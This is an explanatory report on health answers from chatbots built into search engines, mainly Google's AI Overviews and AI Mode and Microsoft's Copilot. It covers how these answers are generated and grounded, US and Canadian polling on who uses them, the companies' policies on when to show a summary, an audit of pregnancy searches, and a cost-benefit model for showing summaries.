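# Health information from chatbots built into search engines

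## What search-integrated chatbots are

A search-integrated chatbot is a language model inside a general search engine that writes answers using pages the engine finds. Google has two. AI Overviews are summaries that appear automatically above or among the ordinary search results, and AI Mode is a conversational mode of Google Search in which the user can ask follow-up questions. Google's Gemini models write the text in both. Microsoft's equivalent is Copilot, which it launched in its Bing search engine in 2023 as Bing Chat. These are general tools that answer questions on many subjects, from laptops to drug interactions. People have long typed health questions into search engines, but since 2023 the engine has often replied with its own text, which they read before opening any website.

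### One question, before 2023 and now

Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure hurts their back, and types "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets".

In 2022 a search engine compared a query with its index, a record of the web gathered in advance, and ranked the matching pages by signals such as how well the text fitted the query and which other sites linked to it. The person got a list of links, each with a line or two of text, to sites such as a national health service, a pharmacy chain or a patients' forum. Google often put a featured snippet at the top, a passage its software had copied from one web page. A snippet could mislead, for instance by leaving out exceptions given in the next paragraph, but somebody had written the text for that page, and the reader could click through to the rest. If pages disagreed, the reader had to open them and work out why.

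The same search now starts a longer process. *A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025), Google's own account of the product, explains that the company's software first determines whether a generated response would be helpful. If so, an AI Overview appears. Otherwise, the person sees much the same page of links as in 2022.

When one does, the system moves on to retrieval, finding web pages for the model to draw on. It doesn't have to search for the question as typed. Google uses a method it calls query fan-out, which splits one question into narrower ones and searches for all of them at the same time. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as the main difference from an ordinary search. The ibuprofen question might become one search on whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure, another on how it interacts with each common type of tablet, and another on which painkillers doctors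 suggest instead. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) points out that the narrower searches can turn up websites that the original wording would have missed. The engine still has to choose among the pages it finds.

The model then writes a single text from the search results, and the system attaches links to the source pages. The search engine can display the answer as paragraphs, though Google has been moving towards images, comparison tables and small interactive tools. The ordinary links still appear further down the page.

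So the chatbot now does the comparing that the reader did by hand in 2022, and the reader can't see it. Owen (2026) points out in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* that a human research assistant would mention it if one of the lookups had found little, whereas the merged answer can put a weak result beside two strong ones without marking it as weak. In the ibuprofen case, the search on blood pressure in general might return ten good pages and the search on one particular tablet a single forum post, and both findings could end up in the same paragraph, in the same tone.

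### Language models, retrieval and grounding

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token it knows, a token being a chunk of text about the size of a short word. After "ibuprofen can raise blood", for example, the token for "pressure" will have a very high probability. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions closely fit real text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds usefully to questions.

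That loop does not look up facts. A model writes correct sentences about common medicines largely because such sentences were common in its training text. Where the text was sparse or contradictory, the model can write a fluent but false sentence that includes a believable dose. Training also stops on some date, so the model does not learn about drug warnings issued afterward. And because the model does not keep a library of its training pages, it cannot reliably show where a sentence came from.

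Retrieval partly remedies these weaknesses. The system adds text from the pages it has found to the model's input along with the question, and the model's predictions continue from that text. If the input includes a health service's page on ibuprofen, the model is much more likely to give the information on that page, including anything the health service changed last week. The answer can also link to the pages. But the model still generates the answer through the same prediction loop, so it can paraphrase too loosely, combine two pages into a claim found in neither, or fall back on its training where the pages don't cover the point.

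Grounding is the degree to which the page cited for a statement supports that statement. For example, a chatbot might say that "a few days of ibuprofen is fine with most blood pressure tablets" and link to a page. The sentence is well grounded if the page states this, but ungrounded if the page only warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, even if a doctor would agree with the sentence. Readers can usually check grounding without medical training by comparing the two texts.

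A sentence can summarize its source faithfully and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Soon after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, the feature told people to eat glue and rocks (Fortune, 2025). In a blog post that month, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, traced such answers to sarcastic forum posts and satire. The software had found real pages and reflected their contents. A health answer can also fail by omission, when every sentence is true and well supported but the answer lacks something the person needed to know. For example, an answer about ibuprofen that dealt only with blood pressure would leave out that the drug can harm the kidneys of people on certain blood pressure tablets.

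### From Bing Chat to AI Mode

The medical publisher BMJ Group dates the arrival of chatbots in search engines to February 2023, when Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed in a company blog post that the new Bing ran on GPT-4 and that preview users had been using an early version of the model for weeks. Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in November 2023. By then it was also available outside Bing, on its own website and in Windows.

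Google tested generated answers with volunteers from May 2023 and released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Google's researchers noticed that some users were deliberately trying to trigger more AI answers. Marini quotes one of the research directors, who said people saw the value of the summaries "but they didn't know when they'd appear". Google addressed this with AI Mode, a separate mode that people could open on purpose. It began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, on a customised version of Gemini 2.0, as Platformer's *Google's new AI Mode is a preview of the future of search* reported that week. Google started rolling it out across the United States a few months later, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, dates its global expansion to October 2025.

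During 2026 Google has been joining AI Overviews and AI Mode together. In January it announced in *Just ask anything* that people could ask a follow-up question to an AI Overview and be taken to AI Mode. By May, in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Google was presenting the two as a single path from a question to a results page with an Overview, and then to a conversation. In August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some Overviews on desktop computers now opened at full length, with a box for follow-up questions already showing. In Kerns's tests this happened whenever the search was for a definition, and the Overview often filled the whole browser window. Looking up "atrial fibrillation" on a laptop is a search of this kind.

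### Which models write the answers in late 2026

Owen compares the model to an engine and the search product to the car around it, since the company can change the engine while the dashboard stays the same. Google has often changed models this way. AI Mode ran on Gemini 2.0 when it launched in March 2025. Paying subscribers got Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default for everyone in May 2026.

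On 12 November 2026 Google changed the default model in AI Mode again, to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced the model for Search worldwide. According to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (Newsroom America, 2026), Google calls it the biggest model upgrade to Search so far and expects it to better handle multi-part questions, typos and very specific requests. Hydrogen also answers the hardest questions in AI Overviews, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). The general default for Overviews had been Gemini 3 since January. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro or Ultra plans can use a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in AI Mode.

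The model behind a Google answer therefore depends on the date, the product, the difficulty of the question and whether the person pays. It has also become harder to identify. Schwartz (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, that the bar at the top of AI Mode no longer showed the model's name, a change first noticed by a user named Gagan Ghotra. Rajan Patel, a Google vice president of engineering, confirmed that the change was intentional and said the company was considering how to bring an indicator back. Until it does, anyone who audits AI Mode (sends it a set of questions from outside and grades the results) has to record the date and account type, because the header doesn't show the model.

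It is less clear which model answers questions in Microsoft's Bing, because the available reports concern office software more than search. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-5 into Copilot in August 2025. *GPT-6.1 Sol is now available in Microsoft Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) reports that this newer OpenAI model reached Copilot Chat in October 2026 and started to arrive in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft also builds its own MAI models, and *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company had begun using them for some app features in place of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The separation between office software and search is weakening, however, as Microsoft began to merge its consumer and workplace Copilot apps in August, according to *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026).

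"Bing runs on GPT-4" therefore describes 2023. Research moves more slowly than the products do. The study of drug information that BMJ Group publicised in October 2024 graded 500 answers from an older version of Copilot than the one a reader would use in late 2026. The newer models probably give better health answers in many respects, but Google published no accuracy figures with Hydrogen, as Owen notes, so outsiders have to measure the size of any improvement on medical questions.

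### Summaries, search chats and standalone chatbots

People who say they "asked Google" or "asked AI" about a symptom can mean quite different things. An AI Overview appears at the top of the results for a person who wanted a list of links and may not have noticed that a machine wrote it. In AI Mode or Copilot in Bing, the person has opened a conversation and can correct a misunderstanding or add a detail in the next message. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports from Google's October 2026 earnings that questions in AI Mode are also about three times as long as traditional searches. A longer question has room for an age, a pregnancy or a list of medicines, if the person thinks to include them.

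Standalone chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's separate Gemini app, may well search the web before answering, but users go to them directly and have no list of search results below the answer to turn to. Some companies also offer dedicated health products. For example, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space for health conversations where users can connect their medical records. This report covers standalone chatbots and health products only for comparison.

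In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* reported user counts that the companies divide in the same way.

| Product | How a person comes to it | Users the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Appears unasked among search results | More than 2.5 billion a month (June 2026) |
| AI Mode | The user opens it, or follows up on an Overview | More than 1 billion a month (June 2026) |
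| Gemini app | The user opens the app or website | More than 1 billion a month (August 2026) |
| ChatGPT | The user opens the app or website | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) |

The rows cannot be added together, because Google has not disclosed how many people use both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and because a weekly count leaves out some less frequent users whom a monthly count would include. The AI Overviews figure is also looser than the others, since it includes anyone who sees a summary after searching for any topic. Microsoft's nearest equivalent figure is older and broader. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2025 that the company's Copilot products had passed 150 million monthly users, including users of its tools for programmers and office workers. None of these counts separates health questions from the rest.

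## Who gets health information this way, and why

Search companies publish little about who asks health questions, so the best evidence comes from opinion polls, most of them American. A weakness of these polls is that they usually ask people whether they use AI, and someone who types a symptom into Google and reads the AI Overview may sincerely answer no.

### Searching and asking AI

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults online and by phone between 24 February and 2 March 2026 about where they had looked for information or advice on their health in the past year. Health professionals were the most common source (80%), followed by search engines (68%), and 32% had used an AI tool or chatbot. Of all adults polled, 29% had asked AI about physical health and 16% about mental health, which means many had asked about both.

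Other polls put AI use for health anywhere from a fifth of adults to nearly two thirds, mostly because they ask different questions. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults how they used chatbots, and 20% said they used them to get medical advice. Four months later Pew asked 3,488 adults about eight separate health uses, such as understanding lab results or getting health information quickly, and 34% chose at least one, as Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Over the same months the share using chatbots for any purpose rose only from 49% to 51% (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the wording must explain most of the jump. "Medical advice" sounds like something a doctor gives, and someone who asks a chatbot what the abbreviations in a blood test mean may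 not think of it that way.

A Harris Poll survey for the publisher of the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, found a much higher figure. Of 2,057 US adults, 62% had used at least one AI tool for medical information, counting voice assistants such as Siri, according to Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026). In Canada, Abacus Data polled 5,001 people for the Canadian Medical Association in November 2025. About half said they turned to Google's AI search results or platforms like ChatGPT for health information, according to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). Abacus did not draw a random sample, so its figures have no margin of error.

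| Poll | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119, US | Ever getting medical advice from a chatbot | 20% |
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480, US | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343, US | Using AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,488, US | Ever using a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
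| CP24, November 2025 | 5,001, Canada | Turning to Google's AI results or platforms like ChatGPT | About half |
| Merck Manuals, published April 2026 | 2,057, US | Ever using AI tools, including voice assistants | 62% |

Whatever the level, use is growing fast. KFF's May poll found 29% using AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Health Populi's *Consumer Adoption of AI for Health and Self-Care* (2026) reports that the investment firm Rock Health found use among US consumers doubled from 16% in 2024 to 32% in 2025. Taken together, KFF's two 2026 figures, 32% using AI for health in the past year and 29% using it at least monthly, would mean there are hardly any occasional users. More likely, the May question prompted people to remember more, or use grew during the spring. Each figure also has a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points.

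### Reading an AI answer without asking for one

Pew's June poll can miss people who read AI answers in search results. Pew first asked everyone whether they ever used "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and put the health questions only to those who said yes. A 70-year-old woman who has never opened ChatGPT, but who looks up her tablets on Google every month and reads whatever is at the top, would say no. Pew would then record her as someone who doesn't use chatbots for health, even though Gemini may have been writing her drug information for two years. KFF's pollsters make the same point about their own 32% figure, saying that much of the public may be getting AI health information without looking for it because search engines now add AI summaries.

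Two polls allow a rough estimate of how many adults both use search engines for health information and read AI summaries. In February, Pew asked whether people ever read "artificial intelligence (AI) summaries at the top of a search engine result". Of all adults, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. KFF began its fieldwork the day after Pew finished, and found that 68% had used a search engine for health in the past year. If people who search for health information are as likely as everyone else to read the summaries, about 41% of adults would do both (0.60 × 0.68).

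Searching for health information and reading AI summaries are related habits because both require using a search engine, so the 60% and the 68% come from the same smaller pool of adults. If one adult in ten never searched the web (an illustrative figure), and the two habits were unrelated among everyone else, the overlap would be 0.60 × 0.68 ÷ 0.90, or about 45%. Age probably raises it further. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that most people in every age group under 65 read AI summaries, but substantially fewer of those 65 and older do. If older people also use search engines less often to look up their health, the people who read summaries and the people who search for health information are largely the same younger people.

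The true figure may be lower. Pew asked about summaries on any subject, and a person might read one about a film but scroll past one about a lump. Not every health search produces a summary, either. If we assume nothing about how the two habits are related, the percentages show only that between 28% and 60% of adults have both.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about it directly in an April 2025 survey of 1,653 US adults. It found that 79% were likely to go online with a question about a symptom or condition, and that 65% of those who search for health information online had seen an AI-generated response at the top of the results. Multiplying the two gives about 51% of adults. That is higher than 41% even though the survey is older, partly because Annenberg asked whether people had seen a summary, not whether they had read it, and whether they were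 likely to search, not whether they had searched. Annenberg does not appear to have repeated the question in 2026. Together, the estimates suggest that between two fifths and half of US adults have come across AI answers while searching about their health, compared with the third who say they use AI for health information.

The undercount is probably greatest among older people. Only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use any chatbot, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but Annenberg found that 49% of online health searchers that age had seen an AI answer above their results. Even that figure may be too low, since it counts only people who noticed one. In August 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,153 adults how often they came across AI summaries on any topic. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 62% of adults under 30 said often or extremely often,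 compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Older people search less, but some may also mistake the summary for an ordinary search result. In the same poll, 13% of adults couldn't say how often they saw one.

### Who turns to AI on purpose, and why

Younger adults are more likely to deliberately ask AI about health, especially mental health. KFF found that 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, compared with 29% of all adults. For mental health, the figures were 28% of adults under 30, 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and over. The pattern is similar in Canada. In a poll described in Liaison Strategies' *AI in Health Care*, 65% of Canadians aged 18 to 34 had used AI for medical advice, compared with 26% of those 65 and over.

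Use also differs by insurance status, but mainly for mental health. Uninsured Americans were about twice as likely as insured ones to have asked AI about mental health (30% against 14%), while KFF found no difference for physical health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, using KFF's data, reports that 40% of uninsured and 31% of insured Americans had asked about either one. KFF warns that young adults are more likely than others to be uninsured, so part of the gap may be due to age.

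Income affects why people use AI for health more clearly than whether they use it. In KFF's May poll, about three in ten people at every income level used AI for health at least monthly. Kikuchi and colleagues, however, found that upper-income adults were more likely than others to use it, as were college graduates, people under 50 and Asian Americans. In the KFF poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, compared with 19% of all users. A quarter of the lower-income users had no regular provider.

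Speed was the most common major reason. KFF found that 65% of users gave wanting quick or immediate information as a major reason, 41% wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% having received test results before they could discuss them with one. US patients often get their results through an online portal as soon as the laboratory releases them, and a chatbot can explain a flagged result at any hour. Among users under 30, 38% gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users 50 and over.

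Privacy both attracts people to AI and worries them. In the KFF poll, 36% of users said a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately, and 18% of all US adults told Pew that they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Yet 77% of adults told KFF they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. These attitudes are compatible, since a person may want to keep a rash from the family doctor and also not want a technology company to store a photograph of it. People's wish for an answer often outweighs their concern, and 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes.

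These are all reasons for choosing AI, but people who read an Overview did not choose it, and neither KFF nor Pew asked them why they relied on the Overview.

### What people ask

In KFF's poll, 27% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, 19% to have a test result or diagnosis explained, 19% to understand or compare treatments, and 16% for help deciding whether to see a doctor or seek care. Pew's figures follow much the same order. Among people who use chatbots, 50% had tried to work out what was causing a symptom, 44% had asked about treatments, 39% about lab results, and 29% about whether to go to a doctor.

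*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, analyzes a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States and the rest from elsewhere, which makes the sample geographically broader than any of the polls. Software removed identifying details, a language model wrote a short summary of each conversation, and a separate classifier sorted the summaries into categories that Microsoft clinicians had drawn up. No person read the conversations used in the analysis.

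| Purpose of the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns, including test results | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness, diet and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| Managing a condition, including medicines | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% |

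Pew counts people who have ever asked a chatbot about something, however rarely, while Microsoft counts conversations, so a student who revises for an anatomy exam every evening adds many. This is why the poll and log figures differ so much. Half of chatbot users have asked what is causing a symptom, but only about a tenth of the health conversations are about symptoms. And 39% of chatbot users have asked about lab results, but explanations of lab or imaging results make up 12.8% of the symptom conversations, or roughly 1.4% of all health conversations.

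The "general information" category probably includes personal questions too. Its largest topic was how particular treatments, medicines and procedures work. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may have just taken it, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues' classifier put ambiguous cases like this in the general category. Nearly one in five conversations were plainly about the person's own symptoms or conditions, and the researchers therefore treat that share as a minimum. Search queries are even more ambiguous because they are typically shorter than chat messages.

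Roughly one in seven of the conversations about symptoms and conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. So even when the system has the user's age, it may not have the patient's. Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing rose in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed, and people asked them more on phones than on desktop computers.

These figures have limits as a guide to search. Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied conversations with the Copilot assistant, and people who read Copilot answers on a Bing results page may have different reasons for asking. The conversations also took place in January, when New Year's resolutions may inflate the number of questions about diet and exercise. Microsoft's tools, including Copilot and Bing, handle more than 50 million health questions a day, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot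 Health for patient data and insights*, so the sample is tiny by comparison.

### Trust, and seeing a doctor afterwards

KFF found that 92% of people who had asked AI about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. Among the same users, 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of adults who hadn't used them. Experience may build trust, but people who distrust AI may also never try it or give up after one try, and a single poll can't show which explains the gap.

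Opinions of the summaries in search results are less favorable. In an August 2025 Pew survey, 53% of people who had seen them had at least some trust in the information, and 6% had a lot. Annenberg asked about AI-generated health information and found that 63% considered it reliable, with 8% choosing "very reliable". Readers seem to treat a summary as a passable first answer. In Annenberg's survey, 65% of health searchers said they always or often went on to follow links to websites. People's memory of their own clicking is weak evidence, though, and a later section covers the better evidence from click records.

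In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from AI chatbots was true or false, as were 69% of those who used chatbots monthly. KFF did not test their ability to do so.

After asking AI about a physical health problem, 58% of users followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who asked about mental health, 42% later saw a mental health professional. About 12% of all US adults asked AI about a physical health problem and did not see anyone about it. Among adults under 30, the figure was 21%, which is well over half of the 36% who had asked AI.

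Skipping the doctor is often reasonable. People don't need an appointment to learn how long a cold lasts, and many who look up a minor rash on an ordinary website don't see a doctor either. The polls don't measure how many of these people needed care, or whether an answer persuaded any of them to stay home. The risk is greater for the 16% of adults who used AI to help them decide whether to seek care, because a falsely reassuring answer could keep them from a doctor who would have caught the mistake. KFF asked its follow-up question only of people who said they had used AI, so the results leave out anyone who read an Overview, didn't report it as using AI, and looked no further.

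Even patients who see a doctor may not mention the chatbot's answer. Only 12% of the health searchers in Annenberg's survey always or often talked to their provider about what they had found online, while 46% rarely or never did. The Canadian poll found that people who followed AI health advice were five times as likely as others to report an adverse reaction or other harm to their health. The Canadian Medical Association has used that figure as a warning, but the figure does not show that the advice caused the harm. People who are already ill have more reason to seek advice and more chances for something to go wrong.

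## Deciding when to answer, warn or send someone to a doctor

AI Overviews appear without the user requesting them, so the search company decides whether a health question gets a machine-written answer. Its software has to make that decision for every search, from a few typed words. The right decision for "how long does a cold last" may be wrong for "chest feels tight since this morning".

### Ways to decide

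The simplest policy is to answer every question. Someone worried about a new medicine at 2 a.m. gets a reply in plain language, however obscure the medicine. But people with the rarest problems get the least reliable answers, and those answers are written as fluently as the rest. The policy also gives some people a few paragraphs to read when they should be calling an ambulance.

An operator can instead block certain topics, such as overdoses or medicines for newborns, so that the engine never generates an answer about them. Outsiders can easily check a block by searching for the topic and seeing whether a summary appears. But the software has to recognize the topic, and worried people often don't name it. A parent might type "baby very sleepy and won't feed" without mentioning an illness. Blocks can also withhold good answers along with bad ones, as when a block on pregnancy stops both bad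 advice about medicines and a good explanation of when babies start to kick.

A system with a confidence threshold estimates how good its answer is and shows it only if the estimate is high enough. This can allow good answers on sensitive subjects, and the engine can answer more questions as its models improve. But if the estimate measures only whether web pages support the answer, even an accurate estimate may let through an answer that misleads a reader who has kidney disease and didn't mention it. Outsiders can see which summaries appear, but not the threshold.

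The engine can also show links alone, as it did in 2022. The reader then has to compare the pages, some of which will be bad.

Companies mix these policies and can add answers that people wrote in advance. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, describes expert-written answer cards that Microsoft shows alongside Copilot's generated text, in partnership with organizations such as Harvard Health. An editor can check a card before anyone reads it, but nobody can do that for a generated answer. Cards suit common questions best, since someone has to write each one.

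### What Google and Microsoft say they do

According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an Overview appears when it would add something to the ordinary results and the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries to keep Overviews off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics" and to limit them where the web has little good material. Health is one of the subjects Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information can do serious damage. For these, Google says that it holds the supporting pages to a higher standard and that in many cases the Overview will tell people when to seek expert advice.

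AI Mode shows links instead of a written answer when Google's systems have low confidence in the answer, or when a search suggests the person is in a vulnerable situation, such as self-harm. Google expected AI Mode to answer far more questions than Overviews do, so a question that gets no Overview may still get a written answer in AI Mode.

Google has both restricted and expanded the range of health searches that get an AI summary. In May 2024, after the answers about eating glue and rocks, the company's blog post *AI Overviews* announced "additional triggering refinements" for health, meaning changes to when a summary appears. In March 2025, BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search* reported that Google was extending the feature to "thousands more health topics", which the company did not name. In January 2026, Google withdrew some summaries about liver tests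 after complaints, and Gizmodo reported that people saw short excerpts from ordinary results instead.

In the 2024 post, Google also said that its tests found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with an Overview. That figure counts breaches of the company's rules on harmful or obscene material, so it is not a rate of medical errors.

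Microsoft uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to look for potentially harmful text in search queries, messages to the chatbot and generated answers, according to its *How Bing delivers search results* (2025). When a classifier flags something, Bing may withhold the answer or send the person to the traditional results. If a search suggests that someone may be thinking of suicide, Bing shows links to prevention services. For people who need a doctor, Copilot connects to directories of US providers. Users can look for one who accepts their insurance, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health*.

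Users can also limit the AI answers they see, though they have less control on Google. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn Overviews off, but they can choose a "Web" filter after each search to see only links. Pureinfotech's *How to turn off Copilot AI responses on Bing search results* describes a Bing setting that removes Copilot's answers from the results page.

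### When summaries appear

Google does not publish its criteria or thresholds, so researchers have to infer them from its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, 26.6% of the 278 health searches and 7.5% of the political ones, so Google seems much more cautious about politics than about medicine.

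The wording of a search affected whether an overview appeared even more than its subject did. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and 9.5% of other searches. Of the 35 searches that began with "can", 34 produced an overview. Based on those figures, "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets" would very probably produce an overview and "ibuprofen blood pressure" probably would not, although the medical risk is the same.

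The health figure is a poor guide to everyday questions, because trending searches follow the news and people's questions about their own bodies rarely trend. A threshold should make the summaries that appear more reliable, but Xu and colleagues could test this only roughly. Across 19 subject areas, they found no statistically significant link between how often Overviews appeared and how often the cited pages failed to support them. With so few areas to compare, they could easily have missed a real link.

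### The audit of pregnancy and baby-care searches

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) studied Google's answers to everyday questions about pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They sampled 1,037 questions on these topics from a public dataset of 10.4 million searches that people had made on Bing. They also took 157 yes-or-no questions and wrote each in three versions, such as "can infants have juice" and the same question with "is it safe" or "is it unsafe", which added 471 searches for a total of 1,508. On 8 and 9 April 2025, an automated browser, set to New York and not signed in to any account, ran all of them on Google. The researchers graded the answers by hand.

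Google showed an Overview for 1,272 of the searches, or 84%. In another 157 cases, the page's code contained an Overview that was not displayed, so Google hid about one in nine of the Overviews it wrote. The remaining 79 searches, about 5%, had no Overview.

The graders rated 16% of the hidden answers as having low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When the page also had a featured snippet, 31% of the hidden answers were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. A working quality check would produce this pattern. But many of the hidden answers contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, so Google may have been hiding answers on contested subjects, which also tend to be inconsistent. Hu and colleagues could not see Google's reasons for hiding answers.

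Small changes in wording also affected whether an Overview appeared. One appeared for 87% of the questions that asked whether something was unsafe and 76% of those that asked whether it was safe. The researchers found no clear sign that the Overview's tone followed the tone of the question.

Google showed both an Overview and a featured snippet on 322 pages, and the two were inconsistent on 32.3% of them. Most often the numbers differed (18.7% of pages). For example, one answer gave a few weeks or months for baby acne to clear, and the other gave a few days to two weeks. On 11.8% of pages the two differed in some other way, such as the conditions they attached or how serious they made a risk seem. They directly contradicted each other on 1.8%, or about six pages. The overall rate of inconsistency rose to 40.7% when the graders compared only the highlighted sentences, which is all that someone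 in a hurry might read.

One of those six came from the search "is it unsafe for me to eat feta when pregnant?" The Overview's answer was yes, with a warning of danger to the mother and fetus. The featured snippet on the same page listed feta among dairy foods that are safe to eat. The risk depends largely on the milk, because feta made from unpasteurized milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

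Here the Overview was more cautious than the snippet, but on a question about lunch meat in pregnancy the snippet gave the stricter advice. An inconsistency could confuse a reader, but it doesn't show which passage is wrong, and Hu and colleagues did not grade the answers for medical accuracy. Some of the number mismatches are also minor. The three people who graded consistency agreed less than the graders of any other measure (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), so other graders might have put the share somewhat higher or lower.

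The audit found that Overviews and featured snippets disagreed on a third of the pages that carried both, which could happen even if the two are equally accurate, as Google claims. The audit covers one country, one language and two days in April 2025. Google has changed its models several times since, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit with the newer ones.

### When showing a summary pays

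An operator choosing between a summary and a page of links has to compare how each affects readers. As a made-up example, suppose that for some question the summary misleads 10% of readers and the links mislead 6%. Showing the summary to 1,000 readers would mislead 40 more people than showing the links, but all 1,000 would get a quick answer.

Let *g* be the value of the quick answer to one reader, and *h* the average harm to a reader whom the page misleads. If the page misleads 40 of every 1,000 readers, showing the summary does more good than harm when 1,000*g* is greater than 40*h*, or when *h* is less than 25*g*. If the quick answer saves five minutes, the average harm to a misled reader must be equivalent to losing less than 125 minutes, or about two hours.

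A wrong answer about how long baby acne lasts probably does less harm than the loss of two hours. Most pregnant women who eat the wrong feta come to no harm, but even a small chance of miscarriage makes a wrong answer about feta far worse, on average, than losing two hours. A search engine can therefore be justified in showing one summary and hiding another, even if both have the same error rates.

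The same calculation gives a threshold for any level of harm. If links mislead 6% of readers, a summary is worth showing as long as the share it misleads is below 6% plus *g*/*h*.

| Harm of misleading a reader, compared with the gain from a quick answer | Largest share the summary can mislead and still be worth showing |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 16% |
| 25 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 7% |
| 1,000 times | 6.1% |

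As the potential harm grows, speed stops mattering and the summary only has to be about as good as the links. If a summary misled 5% of readers and the links misled 6%, hiding the summary would leave readers worse off, however serious the subject. This could happen, because links can be poor. When Hu and colleagues rated the 144 most frequently cited websites in their audit, low-credibility ones such as online shops and social media made up 35% of the ordinary links, compared with 17% of the pages cited in Overviews. These ratings don't measure how many readers came away with a false belief, though.

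An average can also hide the questions on which a summary misleads many readers. Suppose the summary misleads 2% of readers on half of the questions and 18% on the other half, which still averages 10%. On the first half it does better than the links, which mislead 6%, so the engine should always show it. On the other half it misleads 12 percentage points more readers than the links do, so it is worth showing only if the harm is less than about eight times the gain. A confidence threshold helps only if the system is more confident about the first half than the second.

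### Sending people to a doctor

A search engine that answers a health question can still add a safeguard cue, wording that advises the reader to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues found cues in 11% of the visible Overviews and 7% of the featured snippets. In 9% of the Overviews the cue was explicit, presenting medical advice as necessary or important, and in 2% it was only a suggestion, such as seeing a doctor "if needed".

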